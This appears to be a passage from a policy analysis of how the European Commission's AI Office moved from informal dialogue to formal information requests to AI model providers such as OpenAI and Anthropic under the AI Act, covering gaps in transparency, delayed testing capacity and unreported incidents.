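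The Commission has not published a full list of recipients, so an author who cannot find a company's summary does not know whether the Office has already asked for it. This is a weakness of using confidential requests to enforce a duty to publish.

There also seem to be no public cases of the Commission formally evaluating a model, requiring a provider to change or withdraw one, or accepting binding commitments. No complaint from a company that builds on another's model appears to be public either, though a company can file one without announcing it. The scientific panel has discussed the incidents but does not seem to have issued a formal alert.

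### From dialogue to formal requests

In the first four months, the Office broadly followed the Commission's plan to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. It sent copyright requests to companies that had ignored informal questions. It also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

Signing the Code of Practice did not exempt companies from formal scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies the Commission has publicly confirmed as recipients of its requests, both signed it. They also had the best-known incidents, so their cases are little evidence of whether signatories generally fare better. Knowing whether Meta, which refused to sign, received a safety request would be more informative, but the Commission has not said.

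Once the Office moves from voluntary documents to formal requests, a company can be fined simply for giving an incomplete answer, whereas an incomplete voluntary account risks mainly its reputation. The Office also gains written answers that it can later compare with the company's conduct.

Testing the models will probably take longer. Virkkunen said in the spring that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, and Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. But the additional evaluation capacity that Virkkunen announced in July, especially for cybersecurity, is not due to be operational until 2027. Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will therefore probably rest on documents at first.

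The Office sent its first requests quickly but was much slower to decide what to do with the answers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, within two weeks of the first requests, and developers released more models after that. By the time the Commission reaches a decision about the tests in July, the models involved may no longer be on the market.

The Office also learned of both incidents because the companies disclosed them. If the panel's experts are right that many others go unreported, the Office will have to question companies that have not disclosed any. The general questions in the August requests began this, because a company that conceals an incident in its answer now risks a fine.
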